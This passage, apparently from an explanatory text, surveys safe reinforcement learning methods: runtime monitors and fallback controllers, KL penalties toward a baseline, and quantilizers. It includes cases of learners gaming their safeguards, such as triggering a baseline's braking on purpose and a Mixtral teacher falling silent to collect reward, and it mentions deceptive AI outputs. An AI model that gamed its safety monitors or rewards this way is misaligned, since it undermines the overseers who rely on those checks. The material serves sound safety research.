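F(s, a) ⊆ B.

The actions the monitor allows and the actions the baseline takes all lead back into B, so B is invariant. If F is correct, a machine that starts in B therefore stays safe whatever actions the learner proposes.

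For the braking rule, B follows from the formula and contains every state in which the gap ahead is at least the stopping distance, but nobody knows B for a clone. Suppose a clone learned from drivers who never exceeded 1 m/s, and it has completed 3,000 test shifts from the loading dock without an accident. Engineers still wouldn't know from those shifts what it would do if it took over from a learner at 2 m/s. To use a clone as a fallback, they have to test it from the states in which it would take over. They can let the learner drive in a simulator, record the states in which the monitor intervenes, and start the clone from each of them. They also have to repeat the tests as the learner changes, because a better learner gets the cart into different situations.

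### How far ahead to predict

Jäger and colleagues built a Simplex monitor for the delivery robot that has to stay within a metre of its path. Their B is the region of attraction they computed in advance. In simulations that used the same equations of motion as the proof, predicting one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within that limit. They reversed the supervised controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m from its path.

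The same prediction failed badly on the real robot. The table adds up the results of the circular-track tests, which again included randomly injected steering faults.

| Prediction | Largest deviation, depending on track and baseline | Interventions | Interventions in which the robot left the 1 m band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 5.4–11.4 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 1.3–2.3 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s | 0.6–1.1 m | 129 | 3 |
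| 0.75 s | 0.4–0.7 m | 70 | 0 |

The equations leave out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration, so the robot was often outside B by the time the baseline's commands took effect. Predicting further ahead makes up for this by triggering the baseline earlier. But Jäger and colleagues chose the prediction horizon by trial and error, so the proof no longer covers the robot's safety. Seventy interventions without a violation show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 4% would fail, assuming the interventions are independent.

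In the last test, a neural network cloned from manual driving replaced the learner on an urban track. The monitor predicted 0.6 seconds ahead and intervened about once per run, for roughly a second at most. The robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path in all three runs. The monitor's calculation took 0.03 milliseconds on average, so it added almost no computing time.

### Handing control back

If the monitor returns control as soon as the learner's next action passes the test, the two controllers may alternate many times a second. The baseline brakes, the gap becomes just large enough, the learner accelerates, and the baseline brakes again. This rapid switching, called chattering, wears out the brakes, shakes the load, and can keep the machine from making progress.

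The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it. The cart's baseline might take over when the gap falls to the stopping distance, but hand back control only when the gap is a metre longer than that. Jäger and colleagues return control only inside the small ellipse from their stability proof. They tried tightening the ellipse by 10% or 20% and found no systematic difference, probably because it was already much smaller than the region where the learner may drive.

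Hysteresis makes interventions longer. With one of the baselines tested and the longest prediction, an intervention lasted 2 seconds on average on the gentlest circle and almost 13 on the tightest, where the robot had trouble getting back into the ellipse. A learner that has to wait 13 seconds after every mistake collects much less experience of its own.

### Switching on predicted cost: SOOPER

Computing B in advance requires trusted equations of motion. In January 2026, Wendl and colleagues published SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), which learns a model of the machine while it runs and switches according to predicted safety cost.

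Before each step, the program adds up the safety cost of the episode so far. It then predicts the remaining cost if the learner's proposed action goes ahead and the baseline drives from then on. With discounting, the learner may act if

c₍<t₎ + γᵗQ(sₜ, aₜ) < d,

where c₍<t₎ is the discounted cost before step t, Q is the predicted cost from this step onwards, and d is the limit on expected cost.

Suppose d = 10 and the episode has accumulated a cost of 6 so far, with all costs already discounted. If the predicted remaining cost is 3, the total is 9 and the learner acts. If it is 5, the total is 11 and the baseline takes over.

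The baseline can still keep the expected total below 10 because the previous test approved the learner's last action on the assumption that the baseline would take over right after it. The baseline's remaining cost should therefore be below 4 on average. The 5 also includes the cost of letting the learner act once more.

The prediction is deliberately pessimistic. Q adds up, over all the remaining steps,

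cost + λ‖σ(s, a)‖,

where σ measures how uncertain the model is about the next state and λ sets how heavily that uncertainty counts. The remainder of 5 might consist of 3 in predicted cost and 2 for uncertainty. If later data reduce the uncertainty to 0.5, the total in the same situation becomes 9.5 and the learner may act. In this way the learner gains freedom as the model improves, without any change to the limit.

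### What SOOPER's theorem assumes

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within d in every episode of training. They assume that random disturbances to the machine are Gaussian and independent, that its motion, reward and cost vary smoothly, with known bounds, and that its true motion lies within the model's error bars. The baseline must respect the limit from the starting states under every model that is plausible at the outset. They also assume that the baseline's expected cost from any state is no higher than that of the best policy that respects the limit, which is a lot to assume of a clone trained only on careful driving.

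In the proof, once the baseline takes over, it keeps control until the end of the episode. An implementation that returns control to the learner earlier needs a further argument.

The limit applies to the average over episodes, so a single episode can exceed it. SOOPER also can't enforce a limit of zero. Predicted cost is never negative, so with d = 0 the test always fails and the baseline always stays in control. For the cart, which must not hit anything, the braking rule should still override SOOPER's choice of action. SOOPER could limit milder harms, such as jolting the load.

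In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues used several neural networks and treated the networks' disagreement as the uncertainty. They found these estimates reliable in practice, but the theorem assumes the error bars are correct. Increasing λ on a pole-balancing task made SOOPER respect the limit more consistently but lowered its returns.

### Ending the simulated episode

SOOPER's learner trains mainly on episodes simulated by the learned model. Each simulated episode ends when the baseline would take over, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the return the baseline would have obtained from that point.

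Suppose half an hour of a shift remains and the baseline is estimated to make 24 deliveries in that time. A learner that can safely make 28 does better by avoiding the intervention, while one that can make only 20 does better by triggering it. If the intervention ended the episode with a reward of zero, the second learner would keep driving and make four fewer deliveries than the baseline would. Earlier methods left engineers to tune the reward at the end of the episode.

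The simulated task has no separate cost limit, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the learner. The learner can also drive dangerously in the simulation, where a collision harms nobody. Wendl and colleagues add a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Real data from those states improve the model, which lets the monitor approve more actions.

The paper also bounds the total regret, the reward lost so far compared with always acting optimally. The bound grows roughly as √N over N episodes, multiplied by a factor that depends on how hard the machine is to model. If that factor grows slowly, the bound on the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, roughly halving when the number of episodes quadruples.

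### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking robot, a humanoid and a race car. They trained each baseline with the wrong physics, such as a different pole length or weaker motors, and then let the learner continue under the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks, and it matched or outperformed every competing method that respected the limit. It also stayed within the limit when they added uniform random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, although the theorem covers only Gaussian noise.

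The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands a second and must reach a goal behind three tyres. The baseline came from a simple physics simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER achieved about twice the baseline's return after training on the real car, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. In a second version of the test, the baseline came from 25,000 recorded steps, or roughly ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on it without exceeding the limit.

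The car could hit tyres and still stay within the limit. Each hit counted as the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle bump used up little of the allowance. This measure suits a toy car among tyres much better than a cart among people.

### Switching on the learner's value estimate: CALF-Wrapper

Some machines are more likely to fail to reach their goal than to hit something. CALF-Wrapper, the method in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026), combines a trained learner with a baseline known to reach a goal and stay there. In the paper, "base policy" means the learner and "fallback policy" means the baseline.

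The wrapper uses the learner's critic, a network that estimates the return the learner would collect from each state. It keeps a record of the highest estimate so far in the episode:

1. If the current estimate beats the record by at least a threshold ν, the learner acts and the record rises to the new estimate.
2. Otherwise chance decides between them. The learner's probability of getting the step can start as high as 1, but it shrinks towards zero over time.
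3. Inside the goal region, the baseline always acts.

Under these rules, the learner can act only a finite number of times, after which the baseline drives permanently. If the estimate starts at −60 and can never exceed 0, and ν is 0.5, the record can rise at most 120 times. If the learner gets an extra step with probability 0.99ᵗ at step t, the expected number of extra steps is at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

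The baseline then reaches the goal, since Malaniya and colleagues assume it can do so from any state. This assumption is the strongest form of the handover condition. If the baseline succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε from every state, the wrapped machine does too.

The theorem guarantees only that the system eventually reaches its goal. Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper neither detects nor prevents constraint violations, so a cart using it would eventually reach the packing station but might clip several shelves on the way. The theorem also sets no deadline, so a cart that follows a poor learner for most of an episode may run out of time.

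Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper in four simulated environments. The pendulum has to swing upright and stay there, and the cart-pole has to do the same without drifting from the centre. The underwater vehicle has to surface through a narrow opening while avoiding a contaminated zone. The treasure robot can intercept a moving treasure for extra reward before going to its goal. The table shows results with well-trained learners and the wrapper setting they recommend as the default. The goal rate is the share of 100 runs that ended in the goal region.

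| Environment | Learner: return | Learner: goal rate | Baseline: return | Baseline: goal rate | Wrapper: return | Wrapper: goal rate | Steps taken by baseline in wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −341 | 77% | −373 | 100% | −203 | 100% | 85% |
| Cart-pole | −625 | 92% | −763 | 100% | −481 | 100% | 85% |
| Underwater vehicle | −539 | 100% | −660 | 100% | −498 | 100% | 83% |
| Treasure robot | no significant difference from wrapper | 3% midway through training | −30 | 100% | 33 | 100% | 56% |

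On the pendulum and the underwater vehicle, the wrapper's return was significantly higher than both the learner's and the baseline's. The learner contributes most near the start of an episode, when the machine is far from its goal, and the baseline then brings it to the goal. The learner can also be given too many steps. When a more permissive setting let it control about 72% of the treasure robot's steps, the return stayed at 34, but only 6% of runs ended at the goal.

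The wrapper doesn't guarantee a good return. With a poorly trained learner, the underwater vehicle still reached its goal every time under the recommended setting, but its return was −1,889, compared with −660 for the baseline alone. An operator who doesn't yet trust the learner's performance would do better to leave the baseline in control.

### What the intervention rate shows

The last column of the table gives the intervention rate, the share of steps at which the baseline's action replaces the learner's. It is easy to record and usually falls as a learner improves. But on the pendulum, the wrapper did better than either policy alone while replacing the learner's action at 85% of steps. A low rate can be misleading too, because a monitor never intervenes against a danger it doesn't check for.

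Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty commands that caused no unsafe driving but ruined its mission. Some commands made the car skip a required checkpoint, and others sent it through a restricted area or used up its fuel. Tsai and Hariri ran 108 episodes with each monitor.

| What the monitor checks | Fallbacks per episode | Missions completed |
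|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 44% |
| Driving safety, with a Simplex baseline | 1.4 | 44% |
| Collisions, with a trajectory-safety program | 50 | 40% |
| Mission rules in the current state | 30 | 44% |
| Driving safety and mission rules in predicted states | 5.4 | 73% |

The Simplex monitor detected none of the mission faults. This result was almost certain because Tsai and Hariri chose faults that a driving-safety monitor can't detect, so the figures don't show how common such faults are. Similarly, a monitor that checks only the cart's stopping distance would let a learner deliver boxes to the wrong station all day, with an intervention rate of zero. The fourth row is more informative. Its monitor checked the right rules, but often too late, and its 30 fallbacks per episode saved no more missions than doing nothing.

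### What a learner learns from a replaced action

When a safeguard overrides the learner, the designer has to choose how the training program uses the result. Suppose the learner proposes 2 m/s, the cart drives at 1.4 m/s instead, and the trip goes well. If the program credits the good result to the proposal, it reinforces proposing 2 m/s.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare two ways to handle this. Their safeguard replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, so for the cart the action carried out is

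a = min(u, 1.4),

where u is the proposed speed. Safeguarding the environment means treating the safeguard as part of the world. The program records u, and the learner discovers through experience what happens when it proposes various speeds. Safeguarding the policy means treating the safeguard as the learner's last layer. The program then calculates how a change in the learner's parameters θ would change the action after the correction.

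Both have the problem that proposals of 1.5, 1.8 and 2 m/s all produce the same motion and therefore the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. If the safeguard belongs to the policy, the effect of a parameter on the predicted return q is

dq/dθ = (dq/da) · (da/du) · (du/dθ).

For any u above 1.4, da/du is zero, so the product is zero and the learner gets no indication of how to improve its proposal. If the safeguard is treated as part of the environment, the critic has to use data to learn that the return is the same for all these speeds. Its estimate is rarely perfectly flat, so the learner may still get a nonzero gradient.

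Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same whether the safeguard is applied to the environment or to the policy. In their experiments, aliasing did more damage when they safeguarded the policy, but with a suitable penalty this version matched or outperformed the improved environment version in a range of tasks. Safeguarding the environment is simpler because it leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and preserves any guarantees the algorithm has. Safeguarding the policy requires a differentiable safeguard and more computation.

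The penalty for the environment version is usually proportional to the correction. Subtracting w(u − 1.4) from the reward makes a proposal of 1.5 m/s score higher than one of 2 m/s, so the learner can again improve by proposing lower speeds. Earlier studies reviewed by Markgraf and colleagues found that proportional penalties often trained better learners than constant penalties or none, and a later test on real quadrotors confirmed this.

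Switching to a baseline loses even more information about the learner's proposal than choosing the nearest safe action does. If the baseline is deterministic, every rejected proposal in a given state leads to the same baseline action, whether it failed the test narrowly or badly. Some algorithms can also learn from the baseline's action, even though a different policy chose it. This helps the learner estimate the value of the baseline's action, but not what the rejected action would have done.

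### Learners that rely on the baseline

A learner that never experiences a collision may rely on the baseline to brake. Suppose driving at the packing station at full speed saves four seconds per trip, and the resulting intervention loses three. The learner then gains a second per trip by triggering the baseline. At 60 deliveries an hour, a second equals a sixtieth of a delivery, so any larger penalty per intervention removes the incentive. Without a penalty, the habit goes unnoticed until somebody removes the baseline or a wet floor makes braking less effective.

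SAILR, the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, builds such a penalty into training. Its monitor compares the estimated future cost of the learner's action with that of the baseline's action in the same state. It replaces the learner's action if the difference

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_baseline)

exceeds a threshold η. If the estimates are exact, each approved action adds at most η to the expected cost, and replaced actions add nothing. Over 600 steps with η = 0.001, the learner with its safeguard therefore costs at most 0.6 more than the baseline would have from the same start. The learner trains on a modified task that ends with a penalty whenever the monitor intervenes, so it learns to avoid actions that the baseline would have to replace.

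If the penalty is too small, the learner keeps relying on the baseline, and if it is too large, the learner avoids any state in which the monitor might intervene, including those with high reward. Wendl and colleagues also object that SAILR's guarantee of good performance depends on interventions dying out, and that SAILR doesn't give conditions under which they will.

In the SOOPER paper's tests, the algorithm used the baseline less as training went on. In a version where simulated episodes did not end at interventions, the learner kept incurring high costs on the pole and race-car tasks, because it received no signal that the baseline would have stepped in and so had no incentive to change its behavior.

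Another experiment compared baselines for SAILR and SOOPER in a task where a robot had to find a goal half the usual size. SAILR used a baseline that simply braked, while SOOPER used a policy that could already find the larger goal. Both learners started as copies of that policy. SAILR stayed within the cost limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Once the robot had braked, the learner got no useful experience for the rest of the episode. Learners that started from scratch did not master the task in 200 episodes with either baseline.

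Recovery RL (2021) also uses two policies, one for the task and one for returning to safety. As Malaniya and colleagues describe it, a safety critic estimates the discounted probability that the proposed action will lead to a violation, and the recovery policy takes over if this exceeds a threshold. The critic first learns from recorded violations. A warehouse with fifty incident reports has some of this data, but a new kind of machine may have none. Collecting it in a simulator is safer than waiting for accidents. The handover condition applies here too, because a correct warning is useless if it comes too late for the recovery policy to avoid a crash.

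Intervention penalties let the learner drive quite differently from the baseline as long as the monitor does not intervene, whereas other methods penalise any departure from the baseline's actions, even a safe one.

### Training in shadow mode

The most cautious way to begin is in shadow mode, which gives the learner no control. The baseline drives while the learner receives the same sensor readings and proposes an action at every step. The program records each proposal, but the cart never carries it out. The learner can train on the baseline's experience, and the monitor can check each proposal as if the learner were driving.

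Shadow mode adds no risk from the learner's driving, and it also tests the monitor. At ten actions a second, a 1% rejection rate would mean an average of one rejection every ten seconds. Engineers can check these rejections for real dangers and false alarms before an intervention jolts a load. On the delivery robot, for example, a jump in the planned path set off a needless intervention, which is the sort of fault that shadow mode can reveal.

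However, in shadow mode the learner encounters only states that the baseline reaches. If the learner proposes to steer slightly left and the baseline drives straight on, the next state results from driving straight on. The learner's errors therefore can't compound, so the rejection rate in shadow mode can be much lower than the intervention rate once the learner drives.

The recordings also contain only the baseline's actions. If the baseline never exceeds 1 m/s near a crossing, the recordings don't show how the cart brakes there from 2 m/s. The learner may estimate that approaching faster saves time, but it has no evidence that this works. To get that evidence, the learner eventually has to drive the cart, perhaps first at low speed in an empty aisle, with the monitor running and the braking rule ready to take over.

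## Keeping the learner close to the baseline's actions

A training program that penalises departures from the baseline needs a way to measure them. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the baseline takes action a in state s with probability π_b(a | s) and the learner takes it with probability π(a | s), the divergence in that state is

KL(π ‖ π_b) = Σₐ π(a | s) · ln[π(a | s) / π_b(a | s)].

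The KL divergence of the learner's policy from the baseline's is zero if the two policies agree and infinite if the learner ever takes an action that the baseline never takes. It is measured in nats.

### The KL penalty

Let Q(s, a) be the estimated return after taking action a in state s. The program looks for the policy that maximises

Σₐ π(a | s) · Q(s, a) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_b),

where λ is the price of departing from the baseline. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, while keeping their sum at 1, gives ln π = ln π_b + Q/λ + a constant. The best policy is therefore

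π(a | s) ∝ π_b(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

The baseline proposes actions, and the learner reweights their probabilities by exp(value/λ). Suppose the cart's baseline takes the main aisle, which has value 1, with probability 0.9 and a shorter side aisle, which has value 2, with probability 0.1. At λ = 1 the weights are 0.9e ≈ 2.45 and 0.1e² ≈ 0.74, so the learner takes the side aisle about 23% of the time. At λ = 0.25 it takes the side aisle about 86% of the time.

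Developers have often used the same penalty when training language models by reinforcement learning, where the baseline is a model trained only to predict text. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula for that case. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the baseline as the prior and the reward as the evidence. An output with zero probability under the baseline therefore keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

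This gives a strict guarantee only if the baseline never leaves the safe set. A learner that uses only the baseline's actions, in any proportions, then never leaves it either. A clone rarely meets this condition, because it usually gives every action some probability.

### Safe-Support Q-Learning and the smoothed baseline

Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate for an action towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. If the machine has never tried some action there, the estimate for it may be far too high, and taking the maximum selects exactly such errors. In Safe-Support Q-Learning, Lim and colleagues replace the maximum with the best value achievable under the KL penalty, so that the target becomes

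r + γλ · ln Σₐ π_b(a | s′) · exp(Q(s′, a)/λ).

For the two aisles, γ multiplies 1.16 at λ = 1 and 1.46 at λ = 0.25. Ordinary Q-learning would use 2, and the baseline's average is 1.1. Lim and colleagues prove that these updates have a single fixed point. They train the estimates first, then derive the policy from them with the reweighting formula.

There is a complication when the baseline gives some actions zero probability. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) proves that learning with a KL penalty converges, but its proof needs the ratio of the two policies' probabilities to be defined. Lim and colleagues ensure this by mixing in a little of every action:

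π̃_b(a | s) = (1 − η) · π_b(a | s) + η/|A|,

where |A| is the number of actions. They point out that this does not make data collection less safe, because the unsmoothed baseline collects the data. But their formula for the learned policy also uses the smoothed version.

Suppose the cart has a third action, driving through the fire door, which the baseline never takes. With η = 0.03, smoothing gives this action a probability of 1%. The cart has never tried it, and the network wrongly estimates its value at 3.

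| | Main aisle | Side aisle | Fire door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | 1 | 2 | 3 (wrong) |
| Smoothed baseline | 88.3% | 10.7% | 1% |
| Learner, λ = 1 | 71% | 23% | 6% |
| Learner, λ = 0.25 | 2% | 16% | 82% |

Without smoothing, the last column would be zero in every row. In Lim and colleagues' grid task, untried moves kept their initial value of zero, which looked unattractive because no reward there was negative. If the cart lost a point for every second of driving, an untried action's value of zero could look like the highest. The engineers can avoid this problem by using the unsmoothed baseline in both formulas, which still work without the actions that have zero probability.

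### Why a KL penalty towards an imitator can fail

When the baseline is cloned from people, the penalty measures the learner's divergence from the clone, but the engineers care about its divergence from the people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that the divergence from the people can be infinite even when the divergence from the clone is small. For example, suppose no driver ever goes through the fire door, but the clone gives that action a probability of 0.1%. A learner identical to the clone then has zero divergence from the clone and infinite divergence from the drivers.

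More data helps, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives simpler ones more weight. One hypothesis is that people act normally until some event that has never happened before, and from then on do whatever maximises the reward. Data from before the event can't count against this hypothesis, because until then it makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that people always act normally. The imitator therefore has to give it some weight, so after the event the learner can switch to maximising reward with only a limited increase in KL divergence. The bound on this increase depends on how simple the reward and the event are. More data raises the bound only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and these run out very slowly.

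The proof concerns an ideal that nobody can compute, so Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student and another played a teacher, which received reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The teacher's policy could diverge from the original model by at most 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. Switching to silence used up much of the 20 nats, but staying silent afterwards added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent only part of the time.

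GPT-3.5, another language model, compared the transcripts and chose the original teacher over the 10-nat version 85% of the time and over the 20-nat version 89% of the time. A limit of 10 nats allows an output that originally had a probability of one in 22,000 to become certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations contained a teacher who behaved like this. Because longer conversations did not weaken the effect, they advise developers to count the total divergence over an episode instead of the average per word.

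Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give the fire door probabilities of 2%, 0.5% and zero, the imitator uses zero. As long as the true model is in the set, a learner within a given KL distance of the imitator is also within that distance of the demonstrators. The lowered probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several trained models, but are reluctant to endorse that where a mistake could be catastrophic.

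### Quantilizers

The KL divergence is an average, so it allows a large increase in the probability of a rare action. A quantilizer limits the increase for every action separately. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It works as follows:

1. Rank the actions by estimated value.
2. Keep the best fraction q of the baseline's probability. With q = 0.1, this means the best actions that together make up 10% of what the baseline does.
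3. Draw one of them at random, in the baseline's proportions.

A quantilizer makes each action it keeps at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the baseline, and it never takes the others. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's, for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought to measure. If the baseline does harm once in 10,000 cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does harm at most once in 1,000.

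A KL limit of the same size is much weaker here. The quantilizer's divergence from the baseline is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A policy that only has to stay within 2.3 nats of the baseline can raise the probability of that one-in-10,000 harm to almost a third. A policy that maximises estimated value under this limit will do so if the harmful action's estimated value is high enough.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, says that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that keep harm low in this sense. A strategy that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the baseline does can break the bound, because all the harm might come from that action. A strategy that stays within the bound gets the highest value by giving the best actions as much probability as the bound allows.

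Carey (2019) derives a performance guarantee from this in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*. If the baseline's hidden damage averages k, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average measured value minus k/q. Suppose the cart's baseline does hidden damage, such as uncounted scuffs on the floor, worth 0.1 deliveries an hour. Its plans average 50 deliveries, the best tenth average 54, and the best hundredth average 56.

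| q | Measured deliveries | Largest expected hidden damage | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 50 | 0.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.1 | 54 | 1 | 53 |
| 0.01 | 56 | 10 | 46 |

Choosing harder pays only while the measured gain outweighs the extra damage that might come with it.

The guarantee also requires that hidden effects cannot be hugely beneficial. Otherwise, a baseline's hidden harms and benefits could be huge but average to zero, and the quantilizer might keep the harms and drop the benefits. Carey proves that if hidden effects are unlimited in both directions, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

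He tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although its real job was to move forward without falling. Each quantilizer was a clone of the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In all three tasks, an ordinary reinforcement learner earned the flawed reward but did the real job badly, and the quantilizers did the real job better. The results against plain cloning were mixed. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the clone on the hopping robot, but quantilizers were somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. Pinball was the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. A clone of a few selected demonstrations only approximates a quantilizer, and the best tenth of the 380 pinball recordings contains only 38.

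### Quantilizing every step

The factor 1/q applies to one draw. Suppose a crash requires three unusual choices in a row, each of which the baseline makes 5% of the time. The baseline then crashes once in 8,000 runs (0.05³ = 1/8,000). If all three choices rank in the best tenth, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes each of them 50% of the time and crashes once in 8 runs. Each step multiplies the probability by 10, so the crash becomes 1,000 times as likely.

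If harm adds up over the steps, and one step's action doesn't affect what the next can do, the factor stays at 10. A moving machine doesn't meet this condition, because its speed and position carry over from one step to the next. At ten actions a second, an hour of driving has 36,000 steps, and a factor of 10 to the power 36,000 is too large to limit harm.

Quantilizing whole plans brings the limit back to 10 times the baseline's crash rate. The program draws complete three-step plans from the baseline, ranks them, and picks one from the best tenth, so the crash happens at most once in 800 runs. To do this for a full shift, the program would need to simulate everything that might happen in the warehouse.

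### Best-of-N

An easy way to approximate a quantilizer is best-of-N, which draws N actions from the baseline and takes the best one. The harm from the chosen action can't exceed the total harm from all N, so its expected harm is at most N times the baseline's. Best-of-10 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, but doesn't require working out where the best tenth of actions begins. A comment on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-N as simpler and almost as good.

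Choosing the highest-ranked of many actions drawn from the baseline can take a lot of computation. Making an action a thousand times as likely as it is under the baseline takes about a thousand draws, whereas a learner trained with a KL penalty can do it in one. The ranking may also be wrong, so the operators still need to test statistically whether the chosen actions outperform the baseline's.

### Are people a safe baseline?

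All these limits are relative to the baseline. For tasks without written rules, the obvious baseline is a policy that imitates people. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests asking many people to do the task and training a model to propose what they might do. People on AI safety forums disagree about how far to trust this.

In *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 forum post, Carey argues that imitation is "theoretically safe" even when hidden effects have no limits, because it does on average what the demonstrators would have done. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises doubts about real models. If an operator asks a language model for the plan of a good person, the model may produce the plan of someone who only thinks he is good. Asked for an extremely capable biologist, it may describe one whose invention makes engineered pandemics more likely. A model that imitates people accurately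 can produce either result, since people do such things too.

One concern in the same post is that, as q shrinks, the quantilizer draws on rarer outputs, which might include those of a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. According to a reply to the post, this trade-off is fairly unimportant, and the greater danger is a training distribution that was never safe. For a moderate q, the arithmetic supports the reply. With q = 0.1, an output that occurs once in a million draws would occur at most once in 100,000, but a bad habit in 1% of the data can rise to 10%. Rare outputs matter much more under a KL limit or with a tiny q, as Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher shows.

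Researchers also disagree about whether a machine can perform well without departing from human behaviour. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer becomes more powerful than its baseline only by becoming more dangerous. Carey accepts that imitating people can produce thinking that is faster than theirs, but hardly any better. Cohen and colleagues concede that staying close to human behaviour may limit what a superhuman system can do, though they expect their approach to allow performance somewhat above human level.

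Defenders reply that the fair comparison is with a system that maximises reward without any baseline. One suggests training a student model on the filtered outputs, which would avoid drawing many samples each time. Another commenter suggests repeatedly feeding the model its own outputs so that its typical output gradually improves. This may work, but each round of selection can multiply the harm again, so three rounds at q = 0.1 could bring back the factor of 1,000.

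The disagreement about performance hardly matters for the cart, because the best tenth of human driving is probably good enough. It does matter for tasks that no person can do, such as solving an open problem in chemistry, where the baseline might have to be sampled billions of times to get one success.

Views also differ on whether anyone can build a quantilizer. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilization as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* thinks one shouldn't be hard to make from a language model, but expects it to perform poorly. In a 2026 exchange on Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AI still called training a quantilizer an open problem. These views are compatible because drawing ten short answers and choosing one is easy, but nobody has shown how to quantilize months of autonomous work.

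### CIMRL: choosing among an imitator's driving plans

*CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024), from the self-driving company Nuro, applies the same idea to driving by adapting Recovery RL. An imitation model proposes several driving plans for the next few seconds, and a reinforcement learner learns to choose among them. A risk network estimates each plan's future safety cost, and the task policy chooses among the plans whose estimated cost is below a threshold. If there are none, the recovery policy chooses from the whole set.

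The program also lowers a plan's task value as the plan's estimated risk rises, so that the car doesn't change its behaviour abruptly near the threshold. The learner never has to discover how to steer, because every option is already plausible driving.

Booher and colleagues first tested CIMRL in Waymax, a simulator based on recorded traffic.

| Policy | Collisions | Leaves the road | Average distance from the recorded route |
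|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model's most probable plan | 41% | 14% | 29.9 m |
| Reinforcement learning without the plans | 18% | 25% | 0.6 m |
| CIMRL | 17% | 22% | 1.6 m |

CIMRL had far fewer collisions than the imitation model but left the road more often. Booher and colleagues attribute this to small errors in the car's heading, which build up until the imitation model proposes goals that are off the road. A learner that can only choose among these proposals can't correct the problem. The results also give only weak support for using proposals at all, since the learner without them did nearly as well.

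The second test used 30,000 difficult scenes from Nuro's data, with results apparently scaled so that the clone scores 100. CIMRL scored 82 for collisions and 55 for getting stuck. Adding plans from hand-written rules lowered the score for getting stuck to 17 but raised the one for collisions to 88. Some collisions were unavoidable because the other road users in these scenes didn't react to the car. Booher and colleagues write that Nuro can now run CIMRL policies on public roads, but they give no accident figures for those roads.

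CIMRL lacks a quantilizer's limit on harm. Its selection rule does not penalize plans to which the imitation model assigns low probability, so the learner can choose such a plan every time it appears. CIMRL relies on the risk network to screen out bad plans, and that network can make mistakes too.

### RL-AR: blending with a controller

If the baseline is a rule module that outputs a single action, there are no probabilities to reweight. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, take a weighted average of the two actions instead. Their method, RL-AR, carries out

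a = β(s) · a_baseline + (1 − β(s)) · a_learner,

where the weight β(s) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the state. If the baseline recommends 2 units of insulin, the learner 6, and β is 0.9, the patient gets 2.4.

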